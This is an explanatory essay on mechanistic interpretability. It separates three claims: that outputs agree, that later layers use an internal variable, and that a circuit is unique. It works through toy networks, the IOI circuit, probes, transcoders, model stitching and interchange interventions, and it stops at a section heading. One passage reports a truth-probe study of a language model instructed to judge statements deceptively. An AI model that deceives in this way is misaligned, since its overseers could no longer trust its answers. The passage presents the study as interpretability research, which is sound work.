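# Downstream use, output agreement and the uniqueness of circuits in interpretability claims

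## What a claim about the inside of a network says

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs through the quantities it computes in between. Engineers design the training procedure but not the computation it produces, so researchers have to recover that computation afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the effort back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can learn to spread one concept over many units. Between 2016 and 2019, many studies catalogued what information researchers could extract from inside language models. From 2020, the "Circuits" research program of Chris Olah and colleagues pursued the more ambitious goal of finding the algorithms that connect one piece of information to the next.

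A finished explanation of this kind has two components, an algorithm and the place in the network where it runs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call these the "what" and the "where". An example is "The model computes whether the sum carries a one, and these units do it." This explanation contains several claims that need different evidence, though it sounds like one.

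### Activations, layers and a cut

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from earlier units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and usually applies a function to the total, such as turning negative totals into zero. The resulting number is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with the input. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

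We can split the network in two after any hidden layer. The early part, f, turns the input x into a list of activations h, and the late part, g, turns h into the output, so the whole network computes g(f(x)). The layers in g are the downstream layers. Moving the split changes which computations belong to f and which to g, but it doesn't change the network itself.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, use a cut like this to study two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta that gets over 99% of such sums right. In 27 + 64, the ones digits add up to 11, so we write 1 and carry 1. In 18 + 11, they add up to 9 and nothing carries. The model may also compute a carry. The carry would then be an internal variable, which is a quantity that the network is hypothesized to compute between input and output. Its internal code is the pattern of activations in h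 that represents its value.

Such a hypothesis has two parts, one for each side of the cut. The input part specifies which value the variable takes for each input, such as 1 for 27 + 64 and 0 for 18 + 11. The output part specifies how that value affects the answer. The carry adds one to the tens digit, so 27 + 64 without the carry should come out as 81. Anyone with a set of inputs and a recording of h can check the input part. Checking the output part requires knowledge of g, and most of the difficulties in this subject come from g.

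A model's outputs alone don't show what it computes internally or where. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's behavior as the function from inputs to outputs, and many different internal arrangements can compute the same function. The paper illustrates the step from behavior to mechanism with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that four units in its first hidden layer represent the result for the first pair and the other four represent the result for the second. Because they built the network this way, it is clear what it computes and where. When one trains a network of the same shape on the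 same task, they add, looking at the weights gives no insight into whether it implements the algorithm.

### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token an initial vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. Each token position then has a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

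Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information from one token's stream to another's. An MLP layer works on each position separately, and its units are called MLP neurons. At the end, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

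Because layers add to the stream, information that a head writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it, even if no later layer uses it. Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole stream, together with all the weights that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. No single coordinate of the stream is therefore special, and a variable may well be encoded as a direction across hundreds of coordinates.

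One can split a transformer into f and g by taking h to be the residual stream at every token position after a chosen layer. A single position is generally not enough, because attention heads in later layers can still use information from the other positions.

### Circuits and ablations

Several experiments on circuits use the same small task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause.

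*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, does this. Across 100,000 prompts, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time and gave the right name an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. These figures need not conflict, because a model can rank Mary above John and still prefer some third word. But they show that a claim that something "does the task as well as the full model" means little unless it specifies the measure.

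A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to its discoverers, carries out a given behavior. The one that Wang and colleagues found contains 26 attention heads. Its three main groups match three steps of a simple procedure:

1. Duplicate token heads write a signal at the second "John" that this name has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads use that signal to steer the next group away from "John".
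3. Name mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the end of the sentence, where it raises the score of "Mary" as the next token.

A handful of heads cannot run by themselves, so researchers keep the whole network and ablate the other components, meaning they remove those components' contributions. The crudest method is to set each contribution to zero, which Wang and colleagues found to give noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the usual average as a kind of constant. They therefore replaced each ablated contribution with its average over sentences built on the same template, but with three unrelated names in place of the original two. That average preserves the grammar and removes the information about which name occurs twice. Other researchers substitute the component's value on a different input. The reported output of a circuit is therefore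 the output of the whole model after alterations chosen by the experimenter.

Ablation also works in the other direction, where an experimenter disables only one suspected component and checks whether the behavior suffers. If it does, the component matters. Geiger and colleagues note that ablation can help determine whether a model uses a concept but cannot characterize how. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between causal relevance and causal role. An ablated network can also compute its answer in a way that the intact network does not. In the IOI circuit, for example, heads called backup name movers do not normally move the name and take over only when an experimenter disables the regular name movers.

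### Probes

A probe is a separate classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations, without altering the network. Belinkov (2021) reviews the method and its shortcomings in *Probing Classifiers*. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of testing whether the first hidden layer of a translation model carries information about whether the input was English or French. Researchers feed that layer's activations to the probe, use it to predict the language, and adjust it after each mistake until its error levels off. If the final error is low, the language can be decoded from that layer.

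A probe uses h but not g, so a successful probe is evidence about the input side of a hypothesis and leaves the output side open. According to *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), a property has to be extractable for the model to use it, but being extractable doesn't mean that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes models that could not use a certain linguistic property for their task, even though probes reliably recovered it from their activations. Hu and colleagues cite a similar finding in human vision, where the category of a seen object could be decoded across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorized the object.

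### Two networks that look the same

All of this fits into an example small enough to check by eye. Take two networks, A and B, with the same early part. From the input, f computes a value s, which is either +1 or −1, and stores a copy of it in each of three hidden units, so that h1 = h2 = h3 = s. The late parts differ:

- Network A outputs sign(h1).
- Network B outputs sign(h1 + h2 + h3).

Here sign gives +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. When the networks run normally, only two things can happen.

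| s | h1, h2, h3 | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1, +1, +1 | sign(+1) = +1 | sign(+3) = +1 |
| −1 | −1, −1, −1 | sign(−1) = −1 | sign(−3) = −1 |

The two networks have the same outputs and activations on every input, so recording them cannot reveal a difference. Probes cannot distinguish them either, because a probe on h2 gets identical data from both and recovers s perfectly in each.

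But the late parts of the two networks use the units differently. Network A computes its output from h1 alone, so h2 and h3 have no effect on it. Network B sums all three units with equal weight. The location of the value s therefore depends on whether we mean where one can decode it or where the output comes from. One can decode s from each of the three units in both networks, but the output comes from h1 in A and from all three together in B.

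The wording of the claim also matters. "The late part uses s" is true of both networks, but "the late part uses the copy of s in h2" is true only of B. A claim about use has to specify the internal code as well as the variable, or it will be true of networks that work quite differently.

In a similar example, Sutter and colleagues imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, and add one neuron to one of its layers. The neuron is at −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, and has no outgoing connections. Anyone can read the subject's gender off this neuron, but the enlarged model gives the same outputs as the original on all inputs. Units h2 and h3 of network A likewise have no effect on its output. The pair A and B is a harder case in one respect, because a recording of the activations would show the extra neuron but not the difference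 between A and B, which lies entirely in g.

In a network with three hidden units, one can settle the matter by reading the formula for g. This is rarely possible in a model with billions of weights, so researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output. The main tool is the interchange intervention, which replaces an internal code with the value it has on another input.

### Three claims to keep apart

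To claim that outputs agree is to claim that two systems, or one system before and after a replacement, give the same or nearly the same outputs on the tested inputs. Networks A and B agree perfectly. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues measure agreement by circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. An error of zero describes only the end of the computation, where A and B are indistinguishable.

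The claim "the later layers use this variable" is about g. It means that when the network runs normally, the downstream layers compute their results from the internal code in the way the hypothesis describes. For the copy of s in h2, this is true in network B and false in network A, although the two networks always produce the same outputs.

The claim that a circuit is unique means that exactly one candidate in a declared class passes a declared test, with equivalent candidates counted as one. For example, an explanation that only swaps the labels 0 and 1 throughout is equivalent to the original. Méloux and colleagues use "identifiability", a term from statistics, for the corresponding property of a test, which is that only one explanation passes it. They count two explanations of the same behavior as incompatible if the explanations give different algorithms or put the same algorithm in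 different parts of the network. A researcher can show that a circuit passes by testing it alone, but whether it is unique also depends on the circuits in the class that nobody has tested.

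## What agreement of final outputs shows

Output agreement is the easiest of the three claims to check, because an experimenter only has to run two systems on the same inputs and compare the results. But the level of agreement depends on the measure used, and even from a perfect score the experimenter learns little about how the systems computed their outputs.

### Measures of agreement

Circuit error is the fraction of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's. A circuit that matches the model on 970 of 1,000 inputs has an error of 0.03, whether or not the matching answers are correct.

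Task accuracy compares a system's outputs with the right answers, so two systems can have the same accuracy and still disagree often. Suppose a model and a circuit each get 80% of the inputs right. The circuit error is zero if they make the same mistakes, but if their mistakes fall on different inputs, they disagree on 40% of all inputs.

Both measures count only the top answer. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares all the probabilities that two systems assign. If the model assigns probabilities P and the circuit assigns Q, the divergence is the sum of P(i) × ln(P(i)/Q(i)) over all possible answers i. It is zero only if P and Q are identical. Say the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.6 and "John" 0.4, while the circuit gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Both systems put "Mary" first, so on this input they count as agreeing. The divergence is

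0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ −0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The difference matters to anyone who samples text from these systems, because the model would produce "John" four times as often as the circuit. Exchanging P and Q gives 0.23 nats, so a study has to specify the direction as well as the measure. The choice of measure can also affect which circuit an automated search finds.

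Networks A and B from the previous section agree perfectly by all three measures, so a finer comparison of their outputs would show no difference.

### Running a circuit alone

In this test, we ablate everything outside the proposed circuit. Suppose we claim that h2 is the whole circuit in network B, which outputs sign(h1 + h2 + h3). We set h1 and h3 to zero, which is also their average if +1 and −1 are equally common. The late part then receives (0, s, 0) and outputs sign(s), which is always correct. The circuit error is zero, even though the intact network adds three copies of s.

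The same circuit fails in network A, because the output there comes from h1 alone and ablation sets h1 to zero. Ablation creates states that normal inputs never produce, so running a circuit on its own provides some information about the late part that comparing the intact networks does not.

If a circuit passes this test, the late part can produce the right output from a state in which only the circuit's contributions still vary with the input, so the circuit is sufficient under that kind of ablation. The test doesn't show whether the intact network produces its output this way, and for h2 in network B, the intact network does not.

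### Replacing a layer with a trained substitute

MLP layers are hard to interpret directly, so researchers sometimes train a more readable substitute. A transcoder takes the same input as an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output. A penalty during training keeps most of its units, called features, at zero on any given input, so a person has only a few to examine. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to trace circuits.

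*Circuit Tracing*, from the AI company Anthropic, extends this to a whole "replacement model", in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLP layers. Each transcoder feature can contribute to the output of several later layers instead of just one. The researchers then trace the computation on a given prompt through the replacement model. This trace describes the original model only as far as the two models work in the same way.

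They need not. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list by very different procedures. His example is a layer that turns every number in a list into its absolute value. Two units per number are enough for this:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. For x = −0.5, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.5. A transcoder trained on random lists finds almost exactly this solution.

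Olah then made one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...), recur in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed an extra feature that becomes active on p and outputs p. The original layer has no such feature and treats p like any other list. The extra feature reduces the sparsity penalty because it lets the transcoder handle p with one active feature instead of three. Olah found that such features depend on both the repetition and the penalty.

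We can see the difference in mechanism by changing p slightly. The extra feature contributes p × ReLU(λ p·x − b), where p·x is the sum of the first three numbers in x, and λ and b are constants that the transcoder learns. With λ = 1 and b = 2, the feature outputs exactly (1, 1, 1) on p, as the real layer does. Now lower the first number to 0.8:

| First three numbers of the input | Real layer | The extra feature by itself |
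|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.8, 1, 1 | 0.8, 1, 1 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |

In the real layer, each output depends only on its own input, but the extra feature makes all three outputs depend on the sum of all three inputs. This difference suggests a remedy that Olah calls Jacobian matching. A layer's Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. When Olah also penalized differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's, the extra feature disappeared, though some other features remained slightly off. Jacobian matching compares how the two systems respond to small input changes, in addition to comparing their outputs.

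Olah asks readers to treat these results as preliminary and low-confidence. He also gives a reason the problem may be limited. An ordinary transcoder has to reproduce the output of every layer, so it can depart from the original computation only within a layer. Similarly, two sorting programs with the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same program. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom, since its early features can supply what later layers would otherwise compute. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with a known computation, where the transcoder replaced several successive steps with a sum of one-step computations that matched the model's behavior. Both demonstrations come from toy models, so they show that a transcoder can match a model's behavior while computing it differently, but not how often this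 happens in large language models.

When a substitute passes, this shows that the late part can produce the right output from what the substitute gives it, but not whether the original layer computes its output the same way the substitute does.

### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching connects the early part of one network, the sender, to the late part of another, the receiver. The experimenter trains an adapter T between them and keeps both networks fixed. The stitched network computes g(T(f(x))), where f is the sender's early part and g is the receiver's late part. The adapter is usually a linear map plus a constant, because a more powerful one might learn the whole task by itself.

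Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the method to test whether networks with different weights capture the same visual information. Their receiver was AlexNet, an image classifier whose top answer was wrong on 43% of the test photographs. When they substituted another network's early layers without training an adapter, the error exceeded 99%. With a trained adapter after the first layer, the error returned to 43%, even for a sender trained on pictures of places. With the adapter after the fifth layer, it was 50% for a sender trained on the same photographs as AlexNet and 65% for the one trained on places. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers are interchangeable and therefore equivalent, while deeper layers are more specific to their task.

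Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned this into a formal measure, the stitching penalty, which is the error of the stitched network with the best available adapter minus the receiver's own error. The penalty was at most 3% for networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and at most 5% for pairs in which one network had learned from labeled images and the other without labels. They took these results as evidence that successful networks learn similar representations. To check whether the adapter alone could explain the low penalties, they also stitched in an untrained sender, and the penalty was high, especially at later layers.

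Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, dispute that a successful stitch shows that two networks share information. They trained networks on handwritten digits with colored backgrounds. The receiver had learned to recognize digits on randomly colored backgrounds, so color did not help it. One sender had learned to name the color and ignore the digit. They stitched the networks using images in which each digit always appeared on its own color, such as a 0 on red and a 1 on green. At every layer they tried, the stitched network was more accurate than the receiver alone.

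These images still contained digits, so the color network may have passed their shapes along without using them. To address this, Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They took a sender trained only on plain patches of color, stitched it to a receiver trained on gray digits, and used only color patches to train and test the adapter. The receiver alone classified 99.0% of digits correctly, and the stitched network classified 100% of the color patches correctly at every layer.

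They then removed the sender. For each of ten classes, they instead drew one random vector and made thousands of noisy copies of it. An adapter could connect these clusters to the digit network as well. With a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy on the noise was under 5% at the two earliest layers they tried and between 97% and 100% at the four later ones. The classifier's accuracy on ImageNet photographs was 76%.

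Clustering explains these results. The late part of a digit classifier maps ten regions of its hidden-state space to ten answers. If the incoming states already form ten separate clusters, the adapter only has to move each cluster into the region that produces the desired answer. The clusters can come from shapes, colors or a random number generator. When Smith and colleagues made the noise clusters wider, and so harder to separate, accuracy dropped. They also stitched a digit network to itself with all labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. This worked too, particularly at later layers.

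Clustering also limits what we can learn from the untrained sender's failure. The failure shows that a simple adapter can't sort images that the sender has left unsorted, but an adapter might still be able to relabel states that another computation has already sorted. The color patches and the noise required only this relabeling.

A defender of stitching could reply that Bansal and colleagues never trained an adapter on a task foreign to the receiver, whereas the experiments with color patches and noise did. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this departure and defend it as the only way to exclude leaked information. They take success in such cases to mean that a stitch abstracts away from the input patterns that produced the sender's states. This inference seems right, since a test that random noise can pass cannot by itself establish shared information. The experiments are less informative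 about how often stitching misleads in ordinary use.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, trained detectors to distinguish a layer's normal states from abnormal ones, then applied them to the states that the adapter delivers in stitched image classifiers. In most cases, the detectors completely separated these states from the receiver's normal ones, even though the stitched networks were usually very accurate. The late part was therefore giving right answers from states that it never receives in normal operation.

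This can make stitching accuracy a poor measure of similarity. Every layer should be most similar to itself, but in one type of network (a vision transformer) the measure identified the same layer only 24% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, which passed the same check every time. It trains the adapter to reproduce the receiver's normal states rather than to produce the right final answers.

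Researchers also disagree about what a failed stitch means. Balogh and Jelasity think stitching with adapters trained on the task can still provide evidence that two networks are dissimilar. Smith and colleagues object that a failure may only mean training did not find a good adapter. The two points are compatible if the search for an adapter was thorough, but a single short training run is weak evidence either way.

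Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, try to repair the method by using image differences that barely affect the sender. Starting from random noise, they construct an image that gives the sender almost the same hidden state as a real photograph. A receiver that relies on the same cues should also respond similarly to both images, but one that relies on other cues may respond very differently. In that case, training the adapter to match the receiver's responses to the constructed images harms its performance on real ones. This version distinguished networks that relied on different cues but that ordinary stitching had rated as similar. Athanasiadis and colleagues also compare full probability distributions, because accuracy can hide differences on individual images. Their tests cover one network design and small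 images, so it is unclear how widely the repair works.

An ordinary successful stitch shows that the receiver's late part can produce the right outputs from the adapted states. It does not show which information the late part relies on in its own network, or whether the sender's states contain that information.

### Why more test inputs do not close the gap

A circuit is observationally faithful over a set of inputs if it gives the same output as the full model on all of them. Testing on a larger and more varied set, including unusual inputs, makes the claim of faithfulness stronger and will rule out some competing circuits.

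In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image networks on 60,000 pictures of three colored digits, in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited one digit in a picture, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels in 26% of cases, the same rate at which hue-based labels differed from them. Testing on more pictures of the original kind would not have exposed this.

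Such tests can only reveal a difference if some input produces it. In networks A and B, the early part makes h1, h2 and h3 equal for every input. The two late parts differ on states such as (+1, −1, −1), where A outputs +1 and B outputs −1, but no input leads to that state. An experimenter can produce it only by changing the hidden units directly, for example with an interchange intervention.

Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Suppose two hypotheses fit all the observations equally well but disagree about a share d of the possible interventions. Any conclusion we draw from the observations must disagree with at least one of the hypotheses on a share d/2 or more of the possible interventions. Since either hypothesis could be true, we can't guarantee an error below d/2. More data of the same kind does not help, because the limit depends on which situations occur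 in the data, not how often.

In A and B, three units can each be +1 or −1, which gives eight possible settings. The networks disagree on two of them, (+1, −1, −1) and (−1, +1, +1), so d is 25%. Someone who knows only how the networks run normally and has to predict the output for all eight settings risks being wrong on at least 12.5% of them on average.

Sometimes a test already covers every valid input. Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks on XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two binary inputs is true. There are only four possible input pairs, and several different circuits had zero error on all four.

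One can still feed such a network numbers between 0 and 1, or far outside that range. But training may have done little to constrain its behavior on those inputs, so disagreement between the circuit and the network is harder to interpret there. A circuit may correctly describe how the network handles ordinary inputs and still diverge from it on extreme ones, where components outside the circuit begin to affect the output.

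### Where output agreement is enough

A circuit must agree with the model's outputs to account for a behavior. If its answers often differ from the model's, it leaves part of the behavior unexplained, however plausible its components look. Checking agreement takes less work than most tests of internal mechanisms, so it makes sense to do it first. A failure does not necessarily mean the circuit is wrong, because a crude ablation can break a computation that better replacement values would preserve.

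Agreement of final outputs is enough for some purposes. An engineer who compresses a model needs the smaller model to give the same outputs on the inputs that users will send, and it doesn't matter if it computes them differently. Balogh and Jelasity mention a similar use of stitching, in which engineers combine parts of models of different sizes to get the best performance from a given amount of compute. They point out that these combinations can succeed without similar representations. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic position that an explanation only has to predict what the model does or help people manipulate it.

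However, a circuit can predict a network's output without being useful for changing it. The circuit consisting of h2 predicts network B's output perfectly. But if an engineer concluded that h2 produces B's output and set h2 to zero to stop the behavior, the output would not change, because h1 and h3 still add up to 2s.

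## Testing whether later layers use an internal variable

To find out which internal codes later layers use, an experimenter has to change a code and compare the result with what the hypothesis predicts.

When philosophers ask what makes a state a representation, they distinguish between carrying information and using it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses the traditional idea that a state represents something by carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. On that view, a successful probe is evidence of representation. Harding proposed stricter criteria in 2023. *Representation in large language models* summarizes them as requiring that the activations carry information about a property and that the system use that information to perform its task.

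"Use" can still mean several things. For the carry in two-digit addition, we can order the possible claims from weakest to strongest:

1. A probe can decode the carry from the activations.
2. Disturbing the code for the carry affects the answer in some way.
3. The effect depends on the code's content, so it matters whether the code indicates a carry or no carry.
4. The effect is the one the hypothesis predicts, so inserting the code for a carry adds one to the tens digit.

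Each claim can be true while the next one is false, and downstream use requires all four.

### Decodable, with little or no effect

Unit h2 in network A is the simplest case of a value that can be decoded but has no effect. Cases in large models are rarely as clear. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model that they had instructed to judge factual statements deceptively. The probe is one direction in the residual stream after layer 20. Given one true and one false statement, it scores the true one higher about 98% of the time.

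To find which parts of this direction affect the model's answers, they used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. A sparse autoencoder resembles a transcoder, but it reconstructs a layer's own activations instead of predicting an MLP layer's output. They ranked the features once by how closely each aligns with the probe's direction, and once by how strongly a small change in the feature affects the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings. They then removed different sets of 16 features and counted how many answers flipped.

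| Features removed (16 in each set) | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Most sensitive for the model's choice | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's score more than three times as far as removing the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. It also removed more of the residual stream's length (13.9% against 5.7%), so the size of the disturbance does not explain why fewer answers flipped.

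The model does use the probe's direction, since 18.1% of the answers flipped when Tiwari and colleagues removed all of it. But they found that a probe's weights do not show which parts of a code the model depends on. When they also considered how active each feature was, their selection flipped 17.6% of the answers, so information from the probe can still help the search. The main results cover one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

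Removing features can establish that they have an effect, but it provides little evidence about what the effect depends on. In one run with 800 statements, removing the features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as a sign of causal control. But the same pattern would appear if the features added a constant push toward "True", regardless of the statement. One could test this by replacing the features' values with those from a statement of the opposite truth value.

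### An effect that does not depend on content

A replacement of this kind changed the results in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026). The study tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba, on ten questions about capitals, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the answer margin, which is the model's score for the right letter minus its score for the wrong one, and selected 12 MLP neurons that had a large effect on the margin when set to zero.

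Zeroing all 12 neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. Zeroing the same 12 neurons also lowered the margin on rephrased questions, and by 24% on ten new questions. The effects of zeroing each neuron separately added up almost exactly to the effect of zeroing them all together. These results look like good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

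Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with their values on other capital questions. The margin changed by 1% or less, even when the other question had a different correct letter, because the neurons have nearly the same values on all the questions. A typical value has a magnitude of about 2.5 and differs from that neuron's average on the other questions by about 0.12. Setting such a neuron to zero therefore removes a nearly constant value that the later layers rely on. Wang and colleagues noticed this problem with zero ablation in their work on the IOI circuit.

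For example, suppose a hidden unit c is always 1 and the late part outputs sign(c × s). Setting c to zero destroys the output on every input, but replacing c with its value from another input changes nothing, because that value is also 1. Geiger and colleagues make the general point about steering, where an experimenter pushes activations in a chosen direction. Steering can change the output through a part of the network that is the same for every input. In that case, steering may be a good way to control the model without showing how the model distinguishes one input from another.

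The result covers one question format, so the neurons could still encode something all these questions share, such as the fact that the prompt asks for a letter. Testing that would require a different kind of prompt. Yavuz found no sign that the neurons carry anything specific to a question. In a second study, on two-step questions, Yavuz did find neurons whose content mattered.

### Interchange interventions

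An interchange intervention tests content and prediction together. It needs two inputs, a base and a source, and a hypothesis that specifies an algorithm with a variable V and an internal code Z for that variable. The experimenter proceeds in four steps:

1. Run the network on the source and record Z.
2. Run the network on the base, but overwrite Z with the recorded value and let the downstream layers finish.
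3. Run the hypothesized algorithm on the base, but set V to the value it has for the source.
4. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's.

For example, suppose the base is 18 + 11, which has no carry, and the source is 27 + 64, which has one. If the downstream layers use the code for the carry as the hypothesis says, the network should now answer 39. This differs from the correct answers for both the base (29) and the source (91).

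We can write the test as an equation. Let Z(source) and V(source) be the values that the code and the variable have for the source. The intervention succeeds if

network(base, with Z set to Z(source)) = algorithm(base, with V set to V(source)).

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs for which this equation holds. Geiger and colleagues define it as an average over a probability distribution, so the score depends on which pairs the experimenter draws and how often. They also warn that some researchers use the related term "activation patching" to mean an interchange intervention, while others include ablation or arbitrary changes to the activations.

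After the swap, the code wrongly indicates a carry in the base sum. Harding's third criterion requires that the activations could, in principle, misrepresent the property in this way. According to *Representation in large language models*, she includes it because representation should explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation should explain why it fails. That paper rejects the criterion because neither explains anything by itself, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the criterion redundant for its own purposes. Whether or not it belongs in a definition, the ability to be wrong is useful in an experiment. An answer of 39 is the mistake we would expect from someone who carried a one by accident, and it is hard to explain unless the later layers add the carry.

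The test works only if the hypothesis is precise enough to predict the mistake. Arithmetic determines how changing a carry should change a sum. For beliefs, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* notes that the high-level algorithm remains opaque, so it is harder to derive what a model should say after an experimenter changes a belief. If the model's behavior gets worse as the belief becomes less accurate, the paper accepts this as evidence that the model uses the belief. This is weaker evidence than a successful interchange intervention, because many kinds of damage make behavior worse.

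We can also test swaps that the hypothesis predicts will not change the answer. If only the carry matters, we can take the code from any other sum with the same carry and still expect 29. A method called causal scrubbing builds on such replacements. For each part of a proposed circuit, it replaces the values with ones from random inputs that agree on the relevant variable, then measures how much of the model's performance remains. Geiger and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing never sets the variable to a different value in the hypothesized algorithm. It can therefore show that a difference between inputs doesn't matter, but it doesn't test a predicted change in the answer.

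### Swaps in networks A and B

Network A outputs sign(h1) and network B outputs sign(h1 + h2 + h3), so an interchange intervention can distinguish them. For example, the base input could have s = +1 and the source input s = −1.

| Units swapped | h1, h2, h3 afterwards | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1, +1, +1 | +1 | +1 |
| h1 | −1, +1, +1 | −1 | +1 |
| h2 | +1, −1, +1 | +1 | +1 |
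| h2 and h3 | +1, −1, −1 | +1 | −1 |
| All three | −1, −1, −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swapping h1 flips only A's output, and swapping h2 and h3 together flips only B's. Swapping all three units copies the whole hidden state, so the late part receives exactly what it would in the source run. Both outputs therefore flip, and this swap cannot distinguish the networks.

In the table, swapping h2 alone does not change B's output, even though B uses h2, because the other two copies of s still form a majority. Someone who tested the units one at a time would find no effect from any of them and might wrongly conclude that B does not use s at all. The mistake would be to assume that one unit determines the output. The hypothesis that B outputs the majority value of the three units predicts every entry in B's column.

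A reported IIA is hard to interpret unless we know what a code with no effect would score on the same pairs. Suppose we test the hypothesis that the output follows h2, using base and source inputs whose values of s are each +1 or −1 equally often. In half of the pairs, base and source have the same value of s, so the swap changes nothing and the prediction is trivially right. Unit h2 in network A therefore gets an IIA of 50% although it has no effect, while h1 gets 100%. If we count only the pairs for which the hypothesis predicts a changed output, h2 gets 0% and h1 still gets 100%.

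### What separates this from output agreement

An interchange intervention is also judged by the final output, so it might seem to have the same weakness as output-agreement tests. The two kinds of test are closely related. If the base and source are the same input, the swap has no effect, and IIA reduces to ordinary input–output accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues note.

The difference comes from using two inputs and changing only one variable. The rest of the hidden state still belongs to the base, and the hypothesis has to specify in advance how the new value combines with it. One of the examples from Geiger and colleagues, in the task of hierarchical equality, works as follows:

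| | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | pentagon, pentagon (match) | triangle, square (no match) | false |
| Source | square, pentagon (no match) | triangle, triangle (match) | false |
| Base with the source's result for the second pair | match | match | true |

Both inputs have the answer "false", but the hypothesis predicts "true" after the swap. A network that only passed along the source input's answer would output "false" and fail the test.

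With three shapes and four places, there are 81 inputs, so each of the two variables has 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations of base and source. Taking the two variables from two different sources gives 531,441 combinations. The network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand gives the predicted answer in all of them. A rival explanation would have to match the network's answers on all these altered runs as well as on the 81 ordinary ones.

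Some doubt remains, however, because a swap can succeed even when the model does not normally use the variable. The swap creates a hidden state, such as (+1, −1, −1), that may never occur when the network runs normally, and we learn how the downstream layers respond to that state.

### An effect on a different output than predicted

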